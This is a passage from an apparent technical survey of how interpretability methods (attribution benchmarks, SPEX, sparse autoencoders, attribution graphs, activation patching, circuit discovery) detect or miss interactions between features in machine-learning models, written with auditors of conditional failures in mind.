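Gosiewska and Biecek tried to count how often interactions occur. On each of 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, they trained a random forest and three boosted models, which add up many small decision trees. The boosted models used trees of depth 1, 2 or 3. A tree of depth 1 uses a single feature, so a sum of such trees is additive, while trees of depth 2 allow interactions between two features and trees of depth 3 between three. They then used iBreakDown, a method that detects interactions, to explain 50 cases per model, or 5,600 in all.

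The detector calculates a separate effect for each feature and a second difference for each pair, then ranks them all by size. It adds them to the explanation in that order, skipping any feature or pair that includes a feature already used. A pair can therefore appear only if its interaction is larger than the separate effect of either feature. This rule leaves out many moderate interactions, but because there is no minimum size, the detector can also report a trivial interaction between two features that hardly matter.

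Gosiewska and Biecek write that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036 of 5,600, or 36%. The detector reported an interaction in 51% of the explanations for the random forest, and in 46%, 33% and 15% of those for the boosted models with depths of 3, 2 and 1. The last figure should be zero, because the depth-1 models are additive.

Of the 205 false alarms, 192 came from four datasets. On a dataset of spam emails, for example, the detector reported at least four interactions in every explanation of the additive model, but it reported any in only three of the 50 explanations of the random forest.

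The output scale is a likelier cause of the false alarms than the correlations in the data to which Gosiewska and Biecek attribute them. The detector, as they describe it, sets a feature to the same value in every row and averages the outputs. With an additive model, this gives a second difference of exactly zero, however strongly the features are correlated. But boosted classifiers usually add up their trees in log-odds, so if the benchmark explained probabilities, as the paper's Titanic example does, even the additive models would show interactions.

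Subtracting 15 points from the other models' figures would not reliably correct for this, because if the scale is responsible, it affects those models too, by an unknown amount. Leaving out the four worst datasets lowers the overall rate for the three non-additive models only from 44% to 43%. In the benchmark, the detector does report more interactions in models that can learn them, but neither 71% nor 36% is a usable estimate of how often interactions matter.

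### Additive models that are accurate enough

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The depth-1 boosted models are of this kind, so the same benchmark is a rough test of how much accuracy is lost without interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek scored every model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They report a clear difference in AUC between models for only one of the 28 datasets.

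That dataset is an artificial puzzle called monks-problems-2, in which a case is positive if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. No sum of separate effects can express this rule, because each match counts towards a positive answer until there are two and against it afterwards. On the other datasets, the additive models apparently did about as well as the rest. But the benchmark wasn't designed to compare accuracy, and it split each dataset into training and test data only once, so it could easily have missed small differences. AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so converting an additive model's log-odds to probabilities doesn't change its AUC.

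Oh's results also suggest that some of the interactions in a trained model may come from the training method and not from the task. On the diabetes data, the six models' accuracy ranged only from 73.8% to 74.7%, but their interaction shares ranged from 57% to 74%, and the model with the highest share was the least accurate.

A company choosing a model for tabular data thus has good reason to try an additive one first, since overseers could then correctly read its explanations as sums (on the right scale). This doesn't help an overseer who has to check an existing model, because they can learn little about what that model does from an accurate additive alternative. Similar accuracy is also weak evidence about conditional failures, which are often too rare to affect accuracy much.

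### Finding interactions among hundreds of words

A computer can test every combination of twenty features, but not every combination of words in a 300-word film review. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works with up to about 1,000 inputs. It relies on sparsity, the observation that only a few combinations have much effect on a language model's output.

SPEX hides (masks) many different combinations of words and records the model's output for each. It then describes the output as a weighted sum of terms, one for each set of words. A term equals 1 if the mask hides an even number of the words in its set and −1 if it hides an odd number. The weights are called Fourier coefficients, and a large weight on a set of several words indicates an interaction.

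SPEX has to find the large weights without trying every set, since a text of 100 words has about 75 million sets of five. It chooses its masks by a method borrowed from error-correcting codes, which are used to recover messages sent over noisy lines. With each batch of masks, SPEX sorts the weights into groups and measures only the total for each group. Because few weights are large, many groups contain just one large weight. SPEX then changes the masks in a known way, which reverses the sign of that weight if the change affects an odd number of its words. After several such changes, SPEX can work out which words are in the set from the pattern of reversals. For 100 words, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model.

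*ProxySPEX* cuts that number by a factor of about ten. It fits boosted trees to the masked outputs and extracts the weights from the trees. This works because the large weights tend to be hierarchical, meaning that if a set of words has a large weight, so do most of the sets made by dropping one word from it. Trees grow one split at a time, so they find a large set more easily when its subsets also have large weights.

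In this notation, a pure AND rule for two words gives equal-sized weights to each word and to the pair, so it counts as hierarchical even though neither word has an effect on its own. *ProxySPEX* should therefore be well suited to conditional failures. An XOR rule gives weight only to the pair, so it has no hierarchy. In the paper's simulations, the trees do worse on sparse patterns without a hierarchy.

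Both papers test an explanation by using it to predict the model's output for new random masks. Kang and colleagues report predictions up to 20% better than those of additive attributions, and *ProxySPEX* reports an average gain of about 15% to 25% over the best additive method it tested. If these are relative gains in R², the additive formula scored at least four fifths as high as *ProxySPEX*. This fits the earlier finding by Boix-Adsera and Tessler that an additive formula explained about three quarters of the effect of incidental wording. SHAP did much worse than the fitted additive formula. Its R² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than always guessing the average output. As with the tabular models that Tan and colleagues studied, a better additive formula would remove much of the error in a SHAP list.

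Because the random masks hide about half the words, these scores mostly describe how models respond to badly damaged text. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. It is unclear how much additive explanations would miss for a leading model and for the kinds of changes an auditor would make.

Even when the average gain is modest, interactions can be what matters in some cases. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it was true that "You should not pull the lever", the model wrongly chose "false" 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among these two words together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was recognizing the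 standard puzzle. The interaction is a more useful clue than the SHAP scores for someone trying to fix the error, though this is a single example.

### Interactions within and between parts of a prompt

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, asked whether a model's interactions stay the same when someone makes a trivial change to the prompt. They gave multiple-choice questions to 50 open models and divided the log-odds of the correct answer into AND and OR interactions among the words. The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced the output. But a question with 13 words, counting the answer options, has 16,384 possible interactions of these two kinds, and 3% of that is about 490, which is few enough for a computer to handle but far too many for a person to read.

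The researchers then changed details of the layout, such as the separators or the capitalization of "Answers". In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed (from 0.62 to 0.61), while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. When a layout change altered the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions changed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and approximate size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions changed sign, at least doubled or at least halved.

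Interactions among many words were the least stable. Larger models, instruction tuning and worked examples in the prompt made interactions among a few words more stable but did little for those among many. Arithmetic may be part of the reason, because calculating an AND interaction among ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so small independent errors in the outputs grow about 32-fold. Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients partly to avoid this problem. An overseer can't assume that a list of interactions for one prompt will hold for a slightly different version of it.

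The choices people make when they write a prompt also interact. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, tested 1,536 setups of LLaMA and Alpaca, two early families of open models, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The larger models' accuracy ranged from below chance to 67%, depending on the setup. The wording of the instruction mattered most, and it also changed the effects of many other choices. Calibration, which corrects a model's bias towards certain answers, interacted with other choices in eight ways. It lowered accuracy on average for all but the smallest models, but the models whose average accuracy fell still scored highest when calibration was combined with particular instructions and examples.

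Other choices had almost no interactions. Adding more examples or balancing their labels gave small gains regardless of the rest of the setup. Weber and colleagues counted statistically significant interactions but did not measure their size, and the models they tested are now old. Still, their results suggest that an additive reading can be safe for some parts of a prompt and wrong for others, and that auditors should first test combinations that involve the wording of the instruction.

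### Baseline, scale and grouping

These studies can't be combined into one figure for how much input features interact in models, because the measures give different results even for the same rule. Suppose a model follows an AND rule with two conditions, and a researcher explains the model's output for a case where both hold. The results depend on how common each condition is in the background data, assuming the two are independent.

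| How common each condition is | Oh's interaction share | Does iBreakDown report the pair? | Variance that the best sum leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | yes | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | tie | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | no | 5% |

The model is the same in every row. When the conditions are rare, all three measures show a strong interaction. This is reassuring for anyone who already has a rare failing case to explain. The choice of background cases can matter less in practice. When Oh drew them from cases similar to the one explained, the interaction share changed by at most 7 percentage points, although the ranking of the features changed noticeably.

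Interaction measures can give different results even with a fixed baseline. In an example from Baniecki and colleagues, x1 + x1·x2², half of the output at (1, 1) comes from the interaction. Harsanyi dividends correctly attribute 50% of the output to the interaction. Applying Shapley values twice, once to the output and once to the resulting scores, attributes 25% to it, and a similar method based on the model's sensitivity to small changes attributes 22%. Both of these methods assign the rest of the joint effect to the individual features.

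The sign of an interaction can also mislead. Suppose two inputs are each high half the time. Oh shows that an OR rule with both inputs high and an AND rule with only one input high give the same pairwise value, −0.25. In the OR case, either input is enough to produce the output. In the AND case, the low input keeps the high one from having an effect, and an auditor would want to know what happens when both are high. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about models that combine text and images. It adds a separate score for redundancy, which is high when one feature alone does nearly as much as both together.

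The studies also use different output scales. Qin and colleagues use log-odds, and SPEX and *ProxySPEX* use a comparable scale for classifying film reviews, while Oh uses probabilities for classification. This difference alone could make tabular models look more interactive than language models.

Finally, the measured interaction depends on what the researcher counts as one feature. If "not good" is a single feature, the interaction between its two words disappears from the results. The same happens to latitude and longitude if the data contain a neighborhood instead. Kang and colleagues treat each word of a film review as a feature, but for questions about several Wikipedia articles they use whole sentences. With sentences as features, SPEX can find that an answer depends on three facts together, but it can't detect that a "not" reverses the meaning of one of them.

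## Superposition and interactions between features inside networks

In the measurements so far, researchers changed a model's input and recorded its output. Other researchers look inside the network and describe each layer's activations as a sum of internal features. Even when that sum is exact, the output can depend on interactions between features, because the network's later steps are not additive.

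### Features that share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from a simple picture of a layer. If its features have strengths x1, x2 and so on, and directions W1, W2 and so on, the activation is

x1·W1 + x2·W2 + ...

A layer with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another. If the directions can overlap slightly, as they do in superposition, the number it can hold grows exponentially with n.

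The researchers trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions arranged like the points of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference, because each feature looks like a faint version of the ones it overlaps. But rare features seldom occur together, and a threshold can filter out small amounts of interference.

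The activation is a sum of feature directions however much they overlap, so superposition is not itself an interaction. Features interact only when a later step applies a nonlinear function to the sum. This can also happen without superposition, for example when a neuron responds only if two features stored at right angles are both present.

Suppose a unit detects feature C, but the direction it reads also overlaps features A and B by 0.3 each. Each feature has a strength of 1 when present, and the unit outputs the amount by which its total input exceeds 0.35.

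| Features present | Total the unit reads | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| C and A (or C and B) | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| C, A and B | 1.6 | 1.25 |

Neither A nor B leaks anything alone, but together they leak 0.25, as if a weak form of C were present. Someone who tests one feature at a time will find a unit that responds only to C. When C is present, the second difference for A and B is 1.25 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.65 = 0, so A and B interact only when C is absent, which is when the unit should output zero. With smaller overlaps, more features must be active together to cause an error. At 0.15 each, no pair of features leaks, but any three leak 0.1.

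Training may do little to remove such errors. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two yes-or-no features share one dimension and the activation is f1 − f2. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, recovers f1 from the activation and f2 from its negative. This readout is exactly right when at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel, and the readout gives zero for both. No later step could repair this, because the activation is the same as when neither is present. Yet the readout passes every single-feature test, and if each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, it explains about 99% of the variance in each.

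*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, their directions can overlap in a way that strengthens the signal instead of causing errors. If A and B usually accompany C, a small response to both is reasonable evidence of C.

It is also uncertain how far these examples apply to large models. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks. Many neurons in trained models respond to several unrelated things, as superposition would predict, but Shi and colleagues point out that there are other explanations and that nobody has measured how much each contributes. Superposition could plausibly cause a conditional failure, but these papers don't trace any real model's fault to it.

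### Computing many ANDs at once

These leaks are accidental, but a network may also need to combine features to do its task. One neuron can compute the AND of two yes-or-no features, since ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) equals 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Doing this for every pair of 1,000 features, with one neuron per pair, would take 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that far fewer can be enough if only a few features are present at a time. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies the same task in a small trained network, explains that rarity lets unrelated calculations reuse the same weights. The construction works as follows:

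1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a threshold of 1, so that it fires when at least two of them are present.
2. To find out whether features 1 and 2 are both present, average the neurons connected to both.
3. Accept a small error from neurons that fire for another reason.

Suppose 100 neurons connect to both feature 1 and feature 2, and three of these also connect to feature 7. If features 1 and 7 are present without feature 2, only those three neurons fire. The average activation across the 100 neurons is then 0.03, which is easy to distinguish from the average of 1 when features 1 and 2 are both present. No single neuron represents the pair, so an auditor who inspected neurons one by one would not find the AND rule in any of them.

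The number of neurons this takes grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features, or roughly as the square root of the number of features if the features are themselves in superposition. These results describe growth as the number of features becomes very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features the logarithmic factor alone is about 2.5 × 10^10. Using one neuron per pair would take about 5 × 10^11 neurons, so the reduction at that size is at most about 20-fold, and the constants and error tolerance left out of this comparison could erase it.

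Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, build ANDs of more than two features from a tree of pairwise ANDs. A four-way AND, for example, combines the features in two pairs and then combines the results. Between layers, a threshold turns values of at least 3/4 into 1 and values of at most 1/4 into 0. This stops small errors from building up, so nonlinear steps can remove interference as well as create it. Adler and Shavit also show that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but a network of fixed depth that must be able to compute any requested list of ANDs can handle only about as many as the square of its width divided by a logarithm.

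It is harder to show that trained networks do anything like this. Hänni and colleagues prove that one can read every pairwise AND from a wide enough network with random weights. So an auditor who can read "claims to be staff and writes in Portuguese" from a model's activations can't conclude that the model uses that combination, or even that training produced it.

Shi and colleagues recount a dispute that shows how easily such evidence can mislead. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the setup had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva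 and Heimersheim removed the mixing and changed the training objective. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, it spread the computation across neurons, using five to seven for each feature. This is good evidence that a small network can learn to share neurons among features, but the result depends on the objective, and the task didn't involve ANDs.

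### Describing activations with sparse autoencoders

Researchers don't know in advance which features a trained model uses, so they estimate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations through a much larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Each unit is one estimated feature, with a strength z and a direction d, and the reconstruction is a constant plus z1·d1 + z2·d2 + .... A crosscoder does the same for several layers using one shared set of features.

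This format reconstructs an activation but doesn't describe what later layers do with it, so a list of features that includes A and B doesn't show that they leak together. It also can't show how one feature is made from others. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "Starbucks" as an example. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can give Starbucks its own feature, which hides its connection to "star" and "coffee", or it can represent "star" and "coffee" separately, which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention both. Giving Starbucks its own feature resembles what people did in Bye and Cheng's experiment when they treated a harmful pair of supplements as a single cause.

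PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples of features to the sum. Because 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction, the method builds all the joint terms from a small shared set of directions. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, this makes the autoencoder about 3% larger. The researchers compared PolySAE with standard autoencoders on four models, using three ways of limiting the number of active features. For each of six text-classification tasks, they chose the single most informative feature and scored it by F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

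| Model | Standard mean F1 | PolySAE mean F1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The average gain is about 8 points, but it is smallest for the largest model. On Gemma, PolySAE did worse in four of the 18 comparisons, once by almost 15 points. F1 measures how well a single feature matches a category, not how strongly features interact. The joint terms may help by absorbing variation that would otherwise add noise to the individual features.

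Reconstruction error tests more directly whether the activations contain joint effects that a sum misses, and PolySAE did not reduce it overall. Its error was higher than the standard autoencoder's in seven of the 12 setups, lower in three and the same in two. PolySAE becomes a standard autoencoder if its joint terms are set to zero, so it should have reconstructed the activations better if they contained large joint effects that training could find. The simplest reading is that a sum already describes these activations well, although the limited form of the joint terms may also have kept PolySAE from doing better.

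Some of the learned pairs are meaningful. The 10,000 most active features in GPT-2 Small form about 50 million pairs, of which 292,361 had a joint term of noticeable size. A language model rated 70,000 of these, and by its ratings 12% closely matched the concept expected from their two features. The strength of a pair's joint term was almost unrelated to how often the two features occurred together (a correlation of 0.06). Koromilas and colleagues contrast this with a correlation of 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's features. Covariance itself measures how features vary together, which makes the contrast less impressive.

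### Interaction as the error in a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) approaches the problem through compact proofs. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves how well it performs on that dataset. Someone who understands the model should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation, so an explanation of the model can be judged by how short and accurate a proof it allows.

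The proposed proof goes through the network one layer at a time, replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's sum and tracking the error. Part of the error is the difference between a layer's output for all the features together and the sum of its outputs for each feature separately. The paper defines this part as interaction, and it is zero for a perfectly additive layer.

The researchers calculate it using a simpler version for the network's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. At each neuron, they find the feature that contributes most and treat every other feature's contribution as error. They then multiply each of those other contributions by the strength of the neuron's outgoing connections.

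This measure takes little compute because it is linear in the number of features, but it isn't a second difference. Suppose a neuron with no threshold receives 2 from one feature and 1 from another. Its output is 2 with only the first feature, 1 with only the second, and 3 with both, so the features add exactly. The measure still counts the smaller contribution as an interaction of 1 (before the multiplication). In effect, it gives an upper limit on the error from ignoring every feature but the largest. The researchers therefore compared it with Shapley-Taylor indices, which do separate individual effects from pairwise ones, and got similar results when they removed features.

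Most of the experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Penalizing the other contributions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction, and a stronger penalty raised it to 80% with about 20% more error.

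They also tested keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron. In one middle layer, this preserved 10% of the performance that the ordinary crosscoder's full reconstruction recovered, and 63% with a moderate penalty. Both figures come from removing many features at once, so they are more informative about joint changes than removing each feature in turn. However, most of the loss with the ordinary crosscoder could come from discarding many small additive contributions, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that interactions account for the other 90%.

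The story-writing model was the same in every case, and only the crosscoder changed. So how much the features appear to interact depends partly on the chosen description, as it did with "not good". A description with less interaction is useful to an overseer if its features are still understandable, and they seemed to be. With and without the penalty, written explanations of the features were about equally good at predicting when each feature would be active.

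The researchers also used the measure to sort 1,536 features into 73 clusters. They showed GPT-4o the explanations of up to five features from one cluster and asked which of five other explanations belonged with them. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the clusters are meaningful. But grouping features that tend to appear in similar sentences might produce the same result, so this is weak evidence about joint effects.

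The proof doesn't yet work for a whole model because the errors grow too large for its guarantee to be useful. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction looked similar across a range of model sizes, but the measure covers only the MLP layers. The paper also tries using the measure to flag hidden behavior.

### Attribution graphs and their straight lines

Sparse autoencoders describe activations at particular layers, but an auditor usually wants to know how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a way to show this in an attribution graph. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts those layers' outputs. The graph for a prompt shows the active features as points, and the number on each line is the direct effect of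 one feature on another.

The effects are linear because Ameisen and colleagues hold parts of the model fixed. A language model's attention heads determine how much each position in the text draws on each other position, and these attention patterns normally change with the input. The researchers keep the patterns, and the factors that rescale the activations, at the values they had for the prompt. A feature's total input is then exactly the sum of its incoming lines.

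The inputs shown by the lines therefore do add, but the feature then applies a threshold, which can turn the sum into an AND rule. Suppose the customer-service assistant has a feature for giving out account details, and "claims to be staff" and "writes in Portuguese" each add 0.6 to its input. In this kind of transcoder, a feature outputs its whole total if that total exceeds the threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is 1, both conditions together produce 1.2 and either alone produces 0. If the threshold is 0.5, both together produce 1.2 and either alone produces 0.6, so the effects add. The graph for the failing message has the same lines in both cases, so a reader needs the threshold to tell which rule applies.

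A graph for a harmless message would be less informative, because the feature is inactive when the message contains a staff claim in English and the threshold is 1, and the graph omits inactive features by default. Ameisen and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. Their example is a group of "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. To explain why a model made something up, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found those features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

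The researchers also acknowledge other gaps. Features don't capture everything in the activations, so the graphs contain error nodes, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. When the researchers tried a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, error nodes covered almost all of the disguised text, and they couldn't trace why the model refused. Because the method freezes attention, the graphs also don't explain why the model attended to particular parts of the text. For some prompts, they write, this makes the graphs "essentially useless". For example, when asked in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers B. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

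The researchers checked the graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, so the graphs are a useful guide to single changes. One layer after a change, its effects in the original model and in the version used to build the graph pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the errors grew over later layers. Holding attention fixed makes the description exact for one prompt but less reliable once anything is changed.

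### Attention as a sum over pairs

Anthropic researchers addressed part of this gap four months later. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use the fact that an attention score depends on two positions, the one looking for information (the query) and the one that may supply it (the key). If each side is a sum of features, multiplying out the score gives one term for every pair made of a query feature and a key feature:

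score = Σ (strength of query feature i) × (strength of key feature j) × (weight for i and j).

Each term disappears if either of its features is absent, like an AND rule, so its second difference equals the whole term. This interaction comes from the architecture and requires neither superposition nor a threshold. With 100 active features on each side, a single head has 10,000 of these terms for each pair of positions.

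Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of attention heads responded when the stated color matched "banana", and another responded when it didn't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature while strengthening a "red" one, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to first work out a banana's color and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear sign of this.

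The pairs also clarified the multiple-choice question by showing attention heads that tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice among options. Error nodes still partly obscured what makes the model mark 1945 as correct.

The new method is limited because it explains attention scores rather than each position's final share of attention. Positions compete for those shares, since a head that attends more to one must attend less to the others. With only two positions, the share is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, so contributions that add in the score can still look like an interaction in the share, as happens when log-odds are converted to probabilities. The researchers also had to switch from transcoders to sparse autoencoders, so the effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear. In *Decomposing Query-Key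 Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) try to make the pairs more manageable by finding a few groups of directions that people can understand and whose alignment between query and key produces high scores.

### When linear methods work

There is good evidence that simple, additive methods are often enough. When the PolySAE researchers replaced a layer's activations with an ordinary autoencoder's sum, the model kept between 97% and 99% of its predictive performance by their measure, and adding the joint terms never changed that figure by more than 0.3 points. Single features could also identify some properties of a text very well. One ordinary feature from Pythia-1.4B reached an F1 of 98% on a dataset of European Parliament proceedings.

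Steering, in which a researcher strengthens or weakens one feature and watches the output, is a stronger test than recognition because it changes the model. When Anthropic researchers greatly strengthened a feature for transport infrastructure in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's advice for getting to a shop down the street changed from walking there to walking across a bridge. If features had no stable effects of their own, such changes would rarely make sense.

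*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated this kind of work on Llama 3.1, an open model. It reproduced the basic results, but found that steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. We would expect steering to depend on context if features interact. This dependence could also mean that the features were poor, since similar ones were hard to tell apart. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

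The unit that leaks shows how linear methods can succeed in a network with interactions. Whenever C is present, the unit is above its threshold and the effects of A and B add exactly. Any network made of such units is additive for changes too small to push a unit across its threshold, so a researcher who nudges one feature at a time may see predictable effects. Linear methods can also miss information that the network holds. In Shi and colleagues' example of two features sharing one dimension, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU explains almost all of it. A poor score for a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

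Koromilas and colleagues measured what happens when two features change together. For each of 27 concepts, they added the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations and recorded how highly the model ranked a word for the combined concept. With features for "Canada" and "oil", for example, the target was the Keystone pipeline. PolySAE's directions improved the ranking for 230 of 324 prompt-concept combinations and worsened it for three. When results were averaged by concept, PolySAE's directions did better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of the 27 concepts.

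These results are useful to anyone who wants to steer a model, but they don't measure an interaction. The researchers added the two directions as a plain sum, without the joint terms, and compared the result with no steering and with the other autoencoder. The banana experiment also changed two features at once. Computing a second difference also requires the effect of each change on its own. Two more runs for each of the 324 cases, with the target word scored by log-odds instead of rank, would have provided those effects.

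## Circuit experiments that change one component at a time

The steering experiments changed two features together without measuring each one alone. Researchers who search for circuits usually measure components alone but not together. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behavior. To find one, researchers typically change a single component, record how the output changes, and restore the component before changing the next. This gives them one number per component, and it is as easy to assume that these numbers add up as it is with any list of attributions.

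### Patching in two directions

The standard experiment is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark.

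Researchers call the prompt that produces the behavior "clean" and the altered prompt "corrupted". Noising replaces a component's value in the clean run with its value from the corrupted run, which tests whether the behavior depends on that component. Denoising does the reverse, which tests whether the component is enough to restore the behavior. Suppose a component C depends on A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table gives the change in C.

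| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B | C = average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A only | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Noise B only | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Noise both | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Denoise A only | 0 | +1 | +1/2 |
| Denoise B only | 0 | +1 | +1/2 |
| Denoise both | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Noising one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND circuit and neither input of an OR circuit, and denoising does the reverse. The separate effects don't add up to the joint effect in either circuit, though they do in a circuit that averages its inputs.

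Noising A measures its effect with B present, and denoising A measures its effect with B absent, so the gap between the two results is the second difference, which measures how much A and B interact. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove the same relation for any component of a transformer, with the paths that bypass the component taking the place of B. A single number per component can describe both the noising and denoising results only if the interaction is zero.

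Noising is the usual choice. It suits conditional failures because it starts with every cause present, as does removing conditions from a failing message. It has trouble with redundancy. If two components can each produce the fault alone, an auditor who disabled one of them would see no change and might rule it out.

### Components that take over

Redundancy of this kind is well documented in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. They also found eight backup heads, which matter more when the name movers are removed.

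In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups compensate. The intact model favored the right name over the wrong one by 2.57 in log-odds, and removing all three name movers changed that margin by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so adding those effects would miss nearly half the damage.

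Backups rarely hide a component completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier finding that later components make up for about 70% of a lost contribution, and note that the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Real redundancy is therefore a partial version of the OR column, where testing one component at a time makes it look less important than it is, but not irrelevant.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to how these experiments define a cause, which is that A causes B if B would not have happened without A. When two causes are present and either alone would produce B, neither meets the definition. Mueller also notes that this kind of dependence doesn't always carry along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would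 also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can affect a later one and still show no effect on the output. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small Pythia model contained a feature for "the next item" with nothing feeding into it. Mueller found a chain of number and list detectors by measuring effects on that feature instead of on the output.

### Automated searches

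Testing every connection by hand is slow, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It replaces the value on one connection with a corrupted value and permanently removes that connection if the output barely changes. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

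In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other methods on a tiny transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate. No method returned the correct circuit. ACDC found only one of the heads, because removing the first changes nothing and the second then becomes essential. Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts to keep, also found only one head, along with several parts that didn't belong. The third method, which ranks heads by an importance score calculated from gradients, found neither. Conmy and colleagues say that "many easy fixes exist" and that explaining real models should come first.

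A circuit that includes only one input of an OR gate passes the most common check, faithfulness, which tests whether the circuit reproduces the behavior when everything outside it is corrupted. It fails the completeness check, which tests whether removing the circuit eliminates the behavior, because the other input can still produce it. An auditor who wants to know how a fault can arise might need only the faithfulness check, but one who wants to remove the fault needs the completeness check.

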